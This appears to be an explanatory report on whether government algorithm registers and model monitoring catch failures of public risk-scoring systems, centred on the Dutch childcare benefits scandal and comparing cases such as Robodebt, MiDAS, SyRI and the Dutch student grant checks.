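# Do government algorithm registers and model monitoring catch failures?

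## What are algorithm registers and model monitoring, and what counts as catching a failure?

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms or artificial intelligence (AI) systems that a government body uses. Some governments call theirs an inventory or a repository. In model monitoring, the agency that runs a system repeatedly measures how it performs, and which people its errors affect, after it goes into use. Supporters of both hope to find harmful systems sooner than anyone did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

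An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows to work out an answer. The Dutch government's *About algorithms* gives the example of an online grant application, where the program helps to assess immediately whether the applicant meets the conditions. Other algorithms look for patterns in past cases, and some governments use them to search for fraud.

### How a risk-selection algorithm works

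A risk-selection algorithm picks cases, such as benefit claims, for an official to check more closely. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describes how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one. The department feeds personal data from past claims into a machine learning algorithm, which searches for patterns associated with fraud or error. The resulting model scores each new claim. A high score flags the claim, and the department pauses payment before any human has looked at the case. Staff then review the flagged claims, pay those they consider correct and investigate the rest. The outcome of each review goes back into the algorithm.

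Fraud is one reason agencies want such tools. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the UK's National Audit Office found 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims over 18 months for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, worth between £98m and £147m. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) responded in part with a model that screens requests for advances. The requests with the highest risk go to an employee, who approves or declines them.

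The last step in calculating a risk score is usually simple arithmetic. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes a French benefits model in which each trait of a person changes a raw score by a fixed amount, and an S-shaped curve then converts the raw score to a risk score between 0 and 1. On the standard version of that curve, a trait worth one raw point raises the risk score from 0.50 to 0.73 for someone with a raw score of 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 for someone with a raw score of 3. A list of the model's traits alone therefore does not show how much any of them affects a particular person's risk score.

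Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which uses the term "risk profiling", stresses that the patterns describe groups, so an agency checks a person because they resemble others, without any concrete sign that they broke a rule. People can write the selection rules by hand or a model can learn them from data, and in either case an official may or may not make the final decision. Amnesty also describes a feedback loop in which officials find more violations in the groups they check more often, and those findings may then train the next model. Amnesty wants governments to ban such systems in social security, policing and migration, but readers can accept its account of how they work without supporting a ban.

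### Who checks a system, and when

The earliest check is the impact assessment, a written review of a system's risks to people's rights or privacy. Canada's version is a compulsory questionnaire for federal departments that automate decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, which the department answers at the start of design and again before launch. The department publishes the final result and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

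The answers carry points, up to 169 for risk and 77 for mitigation, and a department that scores at least 80% on mitigation gets 15% off its risk score. A hypothetical project with 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, would be at level III of four, "high impact". With a mitigation score of at least 80%, its risk score would fall to about 81 points, or 48%, and it would drop to level II, which has lighter requirements. The Secretariat also instructs staff to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so an unknown risk is scored as a low one.

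Before launch, the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires Canadian departments to develop processes for testing the data and the model for unintended bias. For systems at level II or above, departments must also publish a peer review, or a plain-language summary of one, before launch, according to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

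A register entry describes one system, and the agency fills in a set of fields called the schema. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) quotes a definition that limits registers to systems with some direct impact on citizens, but actual registers differ in which systems they include. The agency that uses the system typically writes the entry, and nobody independent has to verify it. The agency may write it before or after launch, and the Dutch standard allows early registration but doesn't require it.

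Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish algorithm registers in September 2020. Peljto and colleagues report that by 2024 one count had reached 69 repositories worldwide, and a survey had found 34 registers in the European Union. Open national registers are rarer. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which covers 2023 and 2024 and lacks data for the United States and Germany, counted them in 6 of 36 member countries. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries, including 3,611 from the US federal inventory, 1,507 from the Dutch register and 133 from the British one.

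*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, after a system goes into at least partial operation. Tests before launch mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use. Conditions also change after launch. For example, the mix of claimants may shift, so that a model that fitted last year's claims fits this year's less well. Engineers call this drift.

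Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people. They write mainly about generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning. A system described as "monitored" may be checked in only some of these categories. For example, an agency can measure uptime every minute and never run a disparity test, which compares a system's errors or selections between groups of people. Rao and colleagues consider it still an open question who should do the monitoring. Canada's directive gives the task to the department that uses the system.

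An outside audit is an examination by a body that is independent of the agency and has access to the system or its documents. National audit offices are the obvious candidates to do this. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an article on guidance that five of them wrote together, says these audits will probably be mostly special performance audits, which assess whether a programme works, or compliance audits, which check whether it follows the rules. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) published a framework for such audits with five headings: governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls such as access rights and back-ups, and ethics. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* explains that the framework is also available as a spreadsheet, in which auditors can filter the questions by principle, such as fairness. Audit offices have since worked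 together across borders, most recently in the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European association of audit offices.

Checks before launch are somewhat more common than checks after it. The OECD found that 14 of 36 countries require a risk assessment before deployment and 11 conduct audits afterwards. It suggests that early checks fit more easily into existing approval and purchasing procedures. Impact assessments, register entries and monitoring results normally come from the agency that runs the system, so a problem the agency overlooks is likely to be missing from all of them. An outside auditor has a chance to examine what the agency missed.

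### What counts as a failure

The most familiar kind of failure is a wrong decision about an individual. Gilman recounts in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, accused over 40,000 people in two years without any human involvement, and that an audit later found 93% of the accusations wrong. A system can also fail by concentrating its errors on particular groups, even when its overall error rate is tolerable. The DWP's own fairness analysis showed bias in its fraud model, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

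A government can use an algorithm unlawfully even if its scores are accurate. A Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, breached European human rights law, and such a ruling does not require proof that any score was wrong.

A system can also fail by not achieving its purpose. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of flagged cases in which a check finds something wrong. If a model flags 1,000 claims and checks find errors in 100 of them, its hit rate is 10%. If officials also find 100 errors in 1,000 claims chosen at random, the model is no better than random selection. It would then be a failure even if it treated every group alike and broke no law. Amnesty International writes that governments have published remarkably little evidence that these systems work. Amnesty campaigns on this subject, but the OECD's survey gives its claim some support,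 since only 10 of 36 countries reported measuring the impact of any use of AI in government.

All these failures concern the system as an agency uses it, including what officials do with the output. For example, a sound score still does damage if staff treat each flag as proof of fraud.

### Three meanings of "catch"

In the strictest sense, a register or monitoring system catches a failure only if it reveals the failure first. For a register, the evidence would be dated records showing that the agency published an entry, a reader noticed something wrong in it, and the problem became known through that reader before complaints, a press investigation or an audit revealed it. For monitoring, the evidence would be a measurement that alerted the agency before anyone else knew. Even a thorough register entry does not meet this standard if the agency wrote it after a newspaper exposed the system.

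A register may also help people prove a failure they already suspect. A claimant's lawyer could use an entry to show that a system exists, which office is responsible for it and what data it uses. Evidence that a register helped in this way would be a judgment, audit report or news investigation that relies on the entry, preferably for a fact that was hard to get elsewhere. If a journalist already had the fact from a freedom of information request, the register contributed little. Monitoring records can help in the same way once a court or an auditor obtains them.

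The last sense of catching a failure is preventing it. An official who has to write down what a system does, and on what legal basis, may realise that it should not run. The Dutch government counts this among its goals in *About the Algorithm Register*, alongside scrutiny by citizens, organisations and the media. It says that filling in the register forces government bodies to explain their decision-making in understandable terms. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen in the Netherlands, which found that registration had a disciplining effect because it made civil servants reflect on whether a system is justified and how they manage its risks.

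But officials can reflect on a system without preventing a failure. Showing prevention would require a system that officials changed or dropped, and drafts, minutes or interviews that link the change to registration. A comparison between agencies that had to register and similar agencies that did not would be stronger evidence. Both kinds of evidence are hard to find because a prevented failure has no victims to complain about it. A failure first revealed by a register should leave a public trace, so years without a known case count against the claim that registers reveal failures, but are much weaker evidence against the claim that they prevent them.

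### The detection chain

For a reader of a register to expose a failure, several things have to go right in sequence. The agency has to list the system, the entry has to contain enough to reveal the problem, somebody able to understand it has to read it, and somebody with power has to act. The probability that a failing system gets through the whole sequence is a product:

P(exposure and action) = P(listed) × P(entry reveals the problem, given that the system is listed) × P(a capable reader sees it, given a revealing entry) × P(someone acts, given that a reader has seen it)

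Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the formula holds even if the steps are not independent.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links holds half the time. Of 100 failing systems, 50 are in the register. The entry reveals the problem for 25 of those, a capable reader sees it in 12 or 13 cases, and someone acts in about 6 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%). The overall rate can never be higher than the rate for the weakest link. If three links held 90% of the time and the fourth held 10%, also invented figures, the overall rate would be about 7%.

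Research on registers supports the individual links, but not any particular numbers. Das and Guha distinguish institutional scope, which determines what enters a register, from what the schema can represent and from whether agencies fill in the fields. Scope corresponds to listing, while the schema and its completion determine what an entry can reveal. Das and Guha add that public information does not necessarily produce accountability. On the reader and the person who acts, Peljto and colleagues cite Kemper and Kolkman's argument that transparency leads to accountability only if a critical audience can interpret the information and act on it.

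The first probability, P(listed), is the chance that a failing system is listed, which may differ from the chance for systems in general. A government could list nine tenths of its algorithms but leave out the fraud models, and P(listed) would then be low for the systems that matter. Raising one probability can also lower another. In the invented example, a new legal duty that raises P(listed) from 0.5 to 1 should double the product to 12.5%. But if reluctant agencies comply with thin entries, and the chance that an entry reveals the problem falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the product is only 7.5%.

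Having more people read a register entry helps catch a problem only if the entry shows it. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of spotting a visible problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The formula covers only exposure through readers. A lawyer whose client's benefit has been stopped goes straight to the relevant entry, so the chance that a capable reader sees it is close to 1. A register could therefore be useful as proof even if it rarely reveals a failure first. The formula also leaves out prevention inside the agency. If filling in the form leads an official to drop a harmful model, the register has prevented harm even though no entry is ever published.

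## Who found out about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and how?

Parents and their lawyers found out first, from the bills that the Dutch tax authority sent them. The authority's use of nationality in its risk-selection algorithm became known about five years later, after the data protection regulator visited the authority's offices and demanded documents. Much of the damage had causes other than the algorithm, so the case is a harder test for registers than it first appears.

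### How the benefit worked

The Dutch state contributes to the cost of formal childcare for parents, depending on their income. About 583,000 households received this benefit in 2020, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax authority, pays the money as an advance within eight weeks, before anyone can check the claim, and recovers any excess much later.

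That design was a political choice, and it left the scheme open to abuse. From 2011 politicians pushed Toeslagen towards fighting fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

Toeslagen read the benefits law of 2005 as all or nothing, so a small error could cost a family a whole year's childcare benefit. Parents lost all of it if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill. The Council of State, the highest general administrative court, upheld this reading until October 2019. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and the parent could prove they had paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Toeslagen would demand back all €8,000. If the benefit had been reduced in proportion to the costs the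 parent could prove, the debt would have been €400.

### How the model scored a claim

Toeslagen introduced its risk-classification model in 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare location, and gave the application a score between 0 and 1. An employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that officials manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. Toeslagen wrote that officials in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below it. The officials could not see which indicators had produced a score.

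One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Dual nationals with a Dutch passport counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between other nationalities. Being non-Dutch raised the score, though the director of Toeslagen told the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it could not produce a high score alone. The regulator noted in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), its decision to fine the finance minister, that the indicator was in the model because of what officials had found in earlier checks. Choosing an indicator this way can start the feedback loop described earlier.

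Nationality matters in law because a foreign parent needs lawful residence to qualify, but the indicator measured lawful residence poorly. It gave the same value to a German parent registered with a Dutch municipality, who qualified, and a parent from outside the EU without a valid permit, who did not. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that Toeslagen could have combined nationality with registration or permit status, and ruled that the indicator discriminated by nationality without objective justification.

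The regulator did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination, and noted that Toeslagen held no data on race or ethnic origin. But Amnesty International, in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), called the algorithm racial profiling. Data from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, give Amnesty's concern some support. By Equinet's figures, the odds of being selected by the model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018. If Toeslagen had selected 1% of other parents, the 2018 figure would mean that it selected about 5.5% of parents of foreign descent.

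These ratios do not show how much of the imbalance came from the nationality indicator. Other indicators may have acted as proxies. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines a proxy as a feature that correlates with something else, as a postal code may correlate with ethnicity.

Toeslagen dropped the discriminatory indicator in October 2018, six months before the regulator's first visit, because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors. This was a form of model monitoring, but the same procedure would have kept the indicator if it had still predicted errors.

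### What did the damage

A flag from the model had limited direct effects. Toeslagen could hold back the payment and would usually ask the parent for documents. If an official approved the claim, the parent received the benefit and any arrears.

The worst harm came from what officials did when they were not satisfied. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the state secretary for compensation, Sandra Palmen, lists five criteria by which assessors decide whether Toeslagen treated an individual parent with bias:

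- Toeslagen stopped the benefit without an individual assessment.
- It asked the parent for too wide a range of documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It found something missing and did not ask for it.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of the five mentions a risk score. They describe how an office behaved, and the all-or-nothing reading of the law then determined how much parents had to repay. Toeslagen also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them a normal repayment plan. One family from Nijverdal had to repay tens of thousands of euros and fell deep into debt, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026). A court ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully towards them, and an independent examination has since linked the parents' and children's psychological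 problems to the affair.

Group fraud investigations also caused harm, and in these, people selected the cases. A team called CAF, also founded in 2013, pursued childcare organisations that it suspected of organised fraud, and the parents who used them came under suspicion too. The team acted on tips from the police, municipal health services and other offices. The tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the model did not select these cases, although the team occasionally looked up the risk scores of applicants already under investigation.

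CAF and Toeslagen used nationality more crudely than the model did. In January 2014 a tip about false tax returns by 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, led Toeslagen to run a database query on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently claimed a benefit. The query returned 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. A month later two citizen numbers from an old fraud case prompted a query on all Bulgarian applicants, which returned 363 people, 246 of whom Toeslagen judged risky. The regulator found this use of nationality discriminatory as well, though it saw no sign in the meeting minutes it read, from March 2018 to April 2019, that nationality had decided the next steps in an investigation. Equinet gives an odds ratio of 16.10 for the CAF cases in 2014, about twice that of the model.

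A rough calculation also suggests that the model accounted for a minority of the roughly 42,000 recognised victims. If it sent 100 applications a month to officials, it sent about 7,200 between the start of 2013 and the end of 2018, and officials will have approved some of those. The comparison is uncertain because, under the other account of the selection, with its threshold of 0.8, the model could have sent more. But Amnesty, a strong critic of the model, also described it in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) as a small though important part of the scandal.

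### Compensation in 2026

The figure of 42,000 parents is calculated from the compensation payments. In February 2026 the government told the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that by the end of 2025 the compensation agency had assessed all of the just over 69,000 applications it had received. Each recognised parent received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. The payments totalled just over €1.7 billion, according to answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Dividing that total by the average gives about 42,000 parents.

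Some people dispute that number. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC cited seven people close to the assessments who believed the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, and reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about it. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises NRC's findings. If the seven people are right, the true number of victims is roughly half the official one. Palmen rejected the account as incorrect and incomplete in the letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, and refuses to reopen the assessments. The dispute is partly about the tax authority's old dispatch records, which according to Palmen show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied.

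Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further damage, such as lost income or a lost home. More than 20,000 had claimed it by June 2026, and the ministry expected 26,000. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027, but one of the two main routes was handling about 300 claims a month in September and needed to reach 675, according to *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026). The bill may also grow, because a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children in a judgment published on 25 November, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

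### The order of discovery

2013 is a reasonable year to count from because both the model and the CAF team started then, although the all-or-nothing rule was older. The first outsiders noticed a problem about a year later. In 2014 Toeslagen stopped the benefits of some 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of them, could see a pattern that no single family could see. She had only her clients' letters and what Toeslagen handed over in court, which were enough to establish that the treatment was harsh and unexplained, but not to show how Toeslagen had chosen its targets.

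People inside the authority had reason for doubt just as early. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the internal analysis of the Ghanaian query found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and an internal email stressed this. Toeslagen still kept nationality as a standard item in its fraud queries until February 2019. In March 2017 Palmen, then a legal adviser at Toeslagen, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

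In August 2017, four years after the start, the National Ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, a report on 232 of the Eindhoven families. It was the first official report to find that Toeslagen had been disproportionately hard on parents. The Ombudsman could question Toeslagen directly but could only recommend a remedy.

Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws began reporting the story in 2018, using internal documents and sources, while members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers for files. By 2019 the affair was national news. Six to seven years after the model and the CAF team had started, a government advisory committee concluded in its two-part advice, *Omzien in verwondering*, that Toeslagen had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them.

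Separately, the data protection regulator received a tip in April 2017 that Toeslagen kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants in spreadsheets and might be using nationality to choose whom to check. The regulator asked the tax authority, which replied in July 2017 that it held no such data and did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In May 2018 the authority's system still held the dual nationalities of 1.4 million people. The director of Toeslagen did not correct the reply until April 2019.

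The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, made four written demands for information, visited two offices, questioned current and former staff, inspected the computer systems and obtained eight of the model's scorecards, which list the indicators and their points. But Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm the nationality indicator only from that month, although the tax authority admitted using it since 2013. An employee had also deleted old database queries, citing privacy rules. In June 2020, three weeks before the regulator finished its report, the tax authority disclosed another query that contained nationality. The regulator left this query out of the report to avoid delaying publication.

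The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had put investigators on the wrong track several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. An internal note from the Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, records one of the delays. The regulator asked for information in July 2019 and had to set a compulsory deadline in September. It published its report in July 2020, more than three years after the tip and seven years after the model's introduction. In November 2021, it imposed fines totalling €2.75 million for storing dual nationalities, for the indicator in the model and for the use of nationality in fraud investigations. The minister accepted all the findings.

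Parliament's first inquiry questioned officials and ministers under oath and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Amnesty published its report on the model in October 2021, fifteen months after the regulator had described the nationality indicator in detail, so the report mainly drew attention to a model that was already known. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024, eleven years after the start.

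In March 2025 the finance ministry published a study by the consultancy KPMG of RAM, another of the tax authority's models, and concluded that the use of RAM had broken the privacy and security rules of the time, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted in *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (2025).

### Would a register entry have exposed the model?

The national register opened in December 2022, partly in response to the scandal, so it could not have caught this model. Agencies now use it to describe a system's purpose and impact, its legal basis, the role of humans, the data, the technical method, the considerations behind its use and how risks are managed. An entry also gives a risk category and states whether the agency did an impact assessment, as Verboeket and Van den Brink (2026) explain in *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions. The table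 uses what the regulator later established to fill in these fields for the model, as if the register had existed in 2013 and Toeslagen had completed it honestly.

| Field | What an honest entry could have contained | Would it have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and impact | Finds errors early so that parents avoid large repayments; payment may be late during a check | No. It would have sounded like protection for parents |
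| Risk category | "High-risk" or "impactful" | Only by showing readers where to look |
| Legal basis | The 2005 benefits law and the duty to supervise claims | No. The regulator accepted that supervision was a lawful task |
| Human role | An official reviews every flagged application | Only if Toeslagen added that the official could not see the reasons |
| Data | Nationality, children, addresses and other details | Partly. Nationality also had a lawful use in the same benefit |
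| Technical method | A self-learning model with dozens of indicators and a score from 0 to 1 | Yes if it listed the indicators, no if it stopped at this description |
| Considerations and risk management | Why each indicator was necessary, and any tests for bias | Yes. Toeslagen could not justify the nationality indicator |
| Impact assessment | Done or not done | A weak signal. European law required one for high-risk processing only from May 2018 |

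The purpose field is the most awkward for supporters of registers. The director of Toeslagen told the regulator that the model existed to prevent large repayments, and nothing suggests that this was insincere. A register entry in 2014 would have listed that purpose while large repayments were ruining families. The table also has no field for the numbers that would have shown the imbalance, such as the share of each group that the model selected.

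Toeslagen gave the National Ombudsman a written description of the model that was close to a register entry. In the passages that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, Toeslagen explained that the model learned from good and bad applications, that a member of staff reviewed the highest scores, and that an applicant's second nationality was no reason for selection. The statement about second nationality was correct, since the model counted dual nationals as Dutch. But nothing in those passages would have led a reader to the indicator for people without Dutch nationality, so a register entry of the same quality would have been accurate but of little use.

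The best case for the register assumes a more detailed entry that lists every indicator. Privacy-Web's *Amnesty overheid doet te weinig tegen etnisch profileren door algoritmes* reports that Amnesty wants registration to be compulsory for algorithms that select or profile people in the fight against crime and fraud. If Toeslagen had published "Dutch or non-Dutch" as a risk indicator, the regulator could have compared the entry with the letter of July 2017 and seen at once that the letter was wrong. That might have avoided the 21-month wait for a correction. The entry could also have supported a lawsuit. Verboeket and Van den Brink explain that parents challenge their own benefit decisions in the administrative courts, while a case against the use of an algorithm as such belongs in the civil courts. A lawyer has to know that the algorithm exists before bringing a civil case against its use.

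A register might also have prevented the scandal. To fill in the considerations field, someone at Toeslagen would have had to write down why non-Dutch parents should face more checks. When the regulator asked, the authority had no adequate answer, and the minister later admitted that the indicator lacked a sound basis. The regulator proposed a simple alternative that a careful lawyer could have suggested in 2013.

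The best argument against the register is that it relies on agencies to report honestly. In 2017 the tax authority gave a false answer to a regulator that could punish it, so there is little reason to expect that it would have taken more care with an unverified register entry. Even a well-meaning official would have struggled to write an accurate entry, because the authority had not documented the model's early training and the indicators changed regularly.

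The larger objection is that even a perfect entry for the model would have described the wrong thing, because it would have left out the all-or-nothing rule and the CAF team's work. The rule survived for a year after Toeslagen removed the nationality indicator in October 2018. The CAF team worked with tips, database queries, spreadsheets and a fortnightly meeting that followed no fixed policy, and an agency could reasonably decide that none of this is an algorithm.

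By 2017 the Ombudsman had published a clear account of the harsh treatment of 232 families and what was wrong with it, yet most victims still waited years for redress. Lack of information was not the main obstacle by then. In terms of the detection chain, a capable reader had seen the problem, but nobody with power acted. A detailed and honest register entry would probably have led to the finding of nationality discrimination about two years earlier. It probably would not have revealed the scandal itself any sooner, because González Pérez and her clients already knew about the recoveries in 2014 and could not get anyone to stop them.

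## How were other government algorithm failures discovered?

The people harmed, their lawyers and journalists discovered most of the other failures, much as in the childcare benefits case. The table compares eight more government systems that failed. No register exposed any of these failures, but this is weak evidence against registers because four of the eight systems had ended before the first city registers opened in September 2020, and only the Dutch student grant checks certainly ran while a national register existed.

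| System | What it did | What went wrong | In use | Who exposed it, and how | In a public register at the time? | Internal monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Compared the income claimants reported with an average of their yearly income | A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people | July 2015 to November 2019 | Claimants, through complaints and appeals, then legal aid lawyers in court | No, none existed | Unknown |
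| Student grant checks (DUO), Netherlands | Scored students for home visits | Students with a non-European migration background were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing | 2012 to June 2023 | Journalists, through a survey of lawyers and an information request | No | Yes, but no disparity test |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Combined government data to flag possible welfare fraud | Breached human rights law; number of people harmed unknown | 2014 to 2020 | Civil society groups, through a lawsuit | No, none existed | Unknown |
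| MiDAS, Michigan | Accused unemployment claimants of fraud automatically | More than 40,000 people accused, 93% of accusations wrong | 2013 to 2015 | Claimants and their lawyers, through appeals and lawsuits | No, none existed | Unknown |
| Visa-sorting tool, UK | Sorted visa applications into red, amber and green | Used nationality to rate risk; number of people harmed unknown | 2015 to 2020 | The press in 2019, then campaigners through a lawsuit | No, none existed | Unknown |
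| Welfare fraud model, Rotterdam | Scored welfare recipients for investigation | Gave higher scores to women, parents and people not fluent in Dutch; thousands investigated | 2017 or 2018 to 2021 | The city's audit office, then journalists through information requests | Unknown | Unknown |
| Parental benefit model, Sweden | Picked parents claiming for days at home with a sick child | Picked women and people with foreign backgrounds too often; number harmed unknown | From 2013, still in use in 2024 | A government inspectorate, then journalists | Unknown | Unknown |
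| Family benefit model, France | Scored households on benefits for checks | Gave higher scores to people on low incomes; number harmed unknown | From 2010, still in use in 2024 | Campaigners and journalists, through information requests | Unknown | Unknown |

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services built Robodebt to recover benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depend on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office supplied yearly totals. The department averaged each person's yearly income over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, it could raise a debt.

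Income averaging works only for people who earn the same amount all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme points out that many claimants don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't line up.

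Suppose, with invented figures, that a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then spent the other 13 fortnights on benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaged over the whole year, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$400 for each fortnight on benefits and demand A$5,200 that the student did not owe.

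The department then left it to claimants to prove the debt wrong, as Redden, Brand and colleagues describe in *Automating Public Services* (2022). For the oldest debts, claimants could have to find payslips from six years earlier.

This procedure doesn't learn from data or predict anything, and a spreadsheet could do it, so many definitions of AI would exclude it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A complete register of AI systems could therefore have omitted the most expensive failure in the table. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion. The New Daily (2025) gives A$1.76 billion, of which the government recovered at least A$751 million.

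Claimants could see that something was wrong as soon as a debt notice arrived. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, reports that the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet it ran for almost three more years. Several oversight bodies held inquiries during that time. The administrative tribunal also struck down the use of averaging in numerous decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and each settled only one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and keep applying averaging to everyone else.

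Officials also misled the people meant to check them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) names one official who intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. Another official intentionally misled colleagues in the Department of Social Services preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, before the scheme had properly begun. The commission classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. The Dutch tax authority also gave its regulator a false answer in 2017.

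A court case brought by legal aid lawyers finally ended the scheme. In November 2019, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful and stopped raising debts on that basis alone. If a register entry had spelled out the rule in 2015, such a case might have come sooner. After 2016, an entry would have added little, because critics had worked out the rule for themselves. By then, as in the childcare benefits case, no one with power would act.

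The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One was to set up a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Public criticism of the scheme began in 2016, and claimants received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022 from a first class action. Their lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. The government expects the first payments from the new settlement before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

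### The Dutch student grant checks

The Dutch education agency DUO pays students a higher grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk-selection algorithm to find students who claimed the higher grant while living at home. After the press exposed the checks in 2023, DUO hired a foundation to examine them. The foundation's first report, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), gives the formula:

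risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + points for irregularities in the address and age records)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training and 0.8 for research universities. If a student from each group had 100 points inside the brackets, their scores would be 120 and 80. Officials had chosen the criteria around 2010, largely from experience and common sense, and had not documented why they were suitable. Like Robodebt, the system did not use machine learning.

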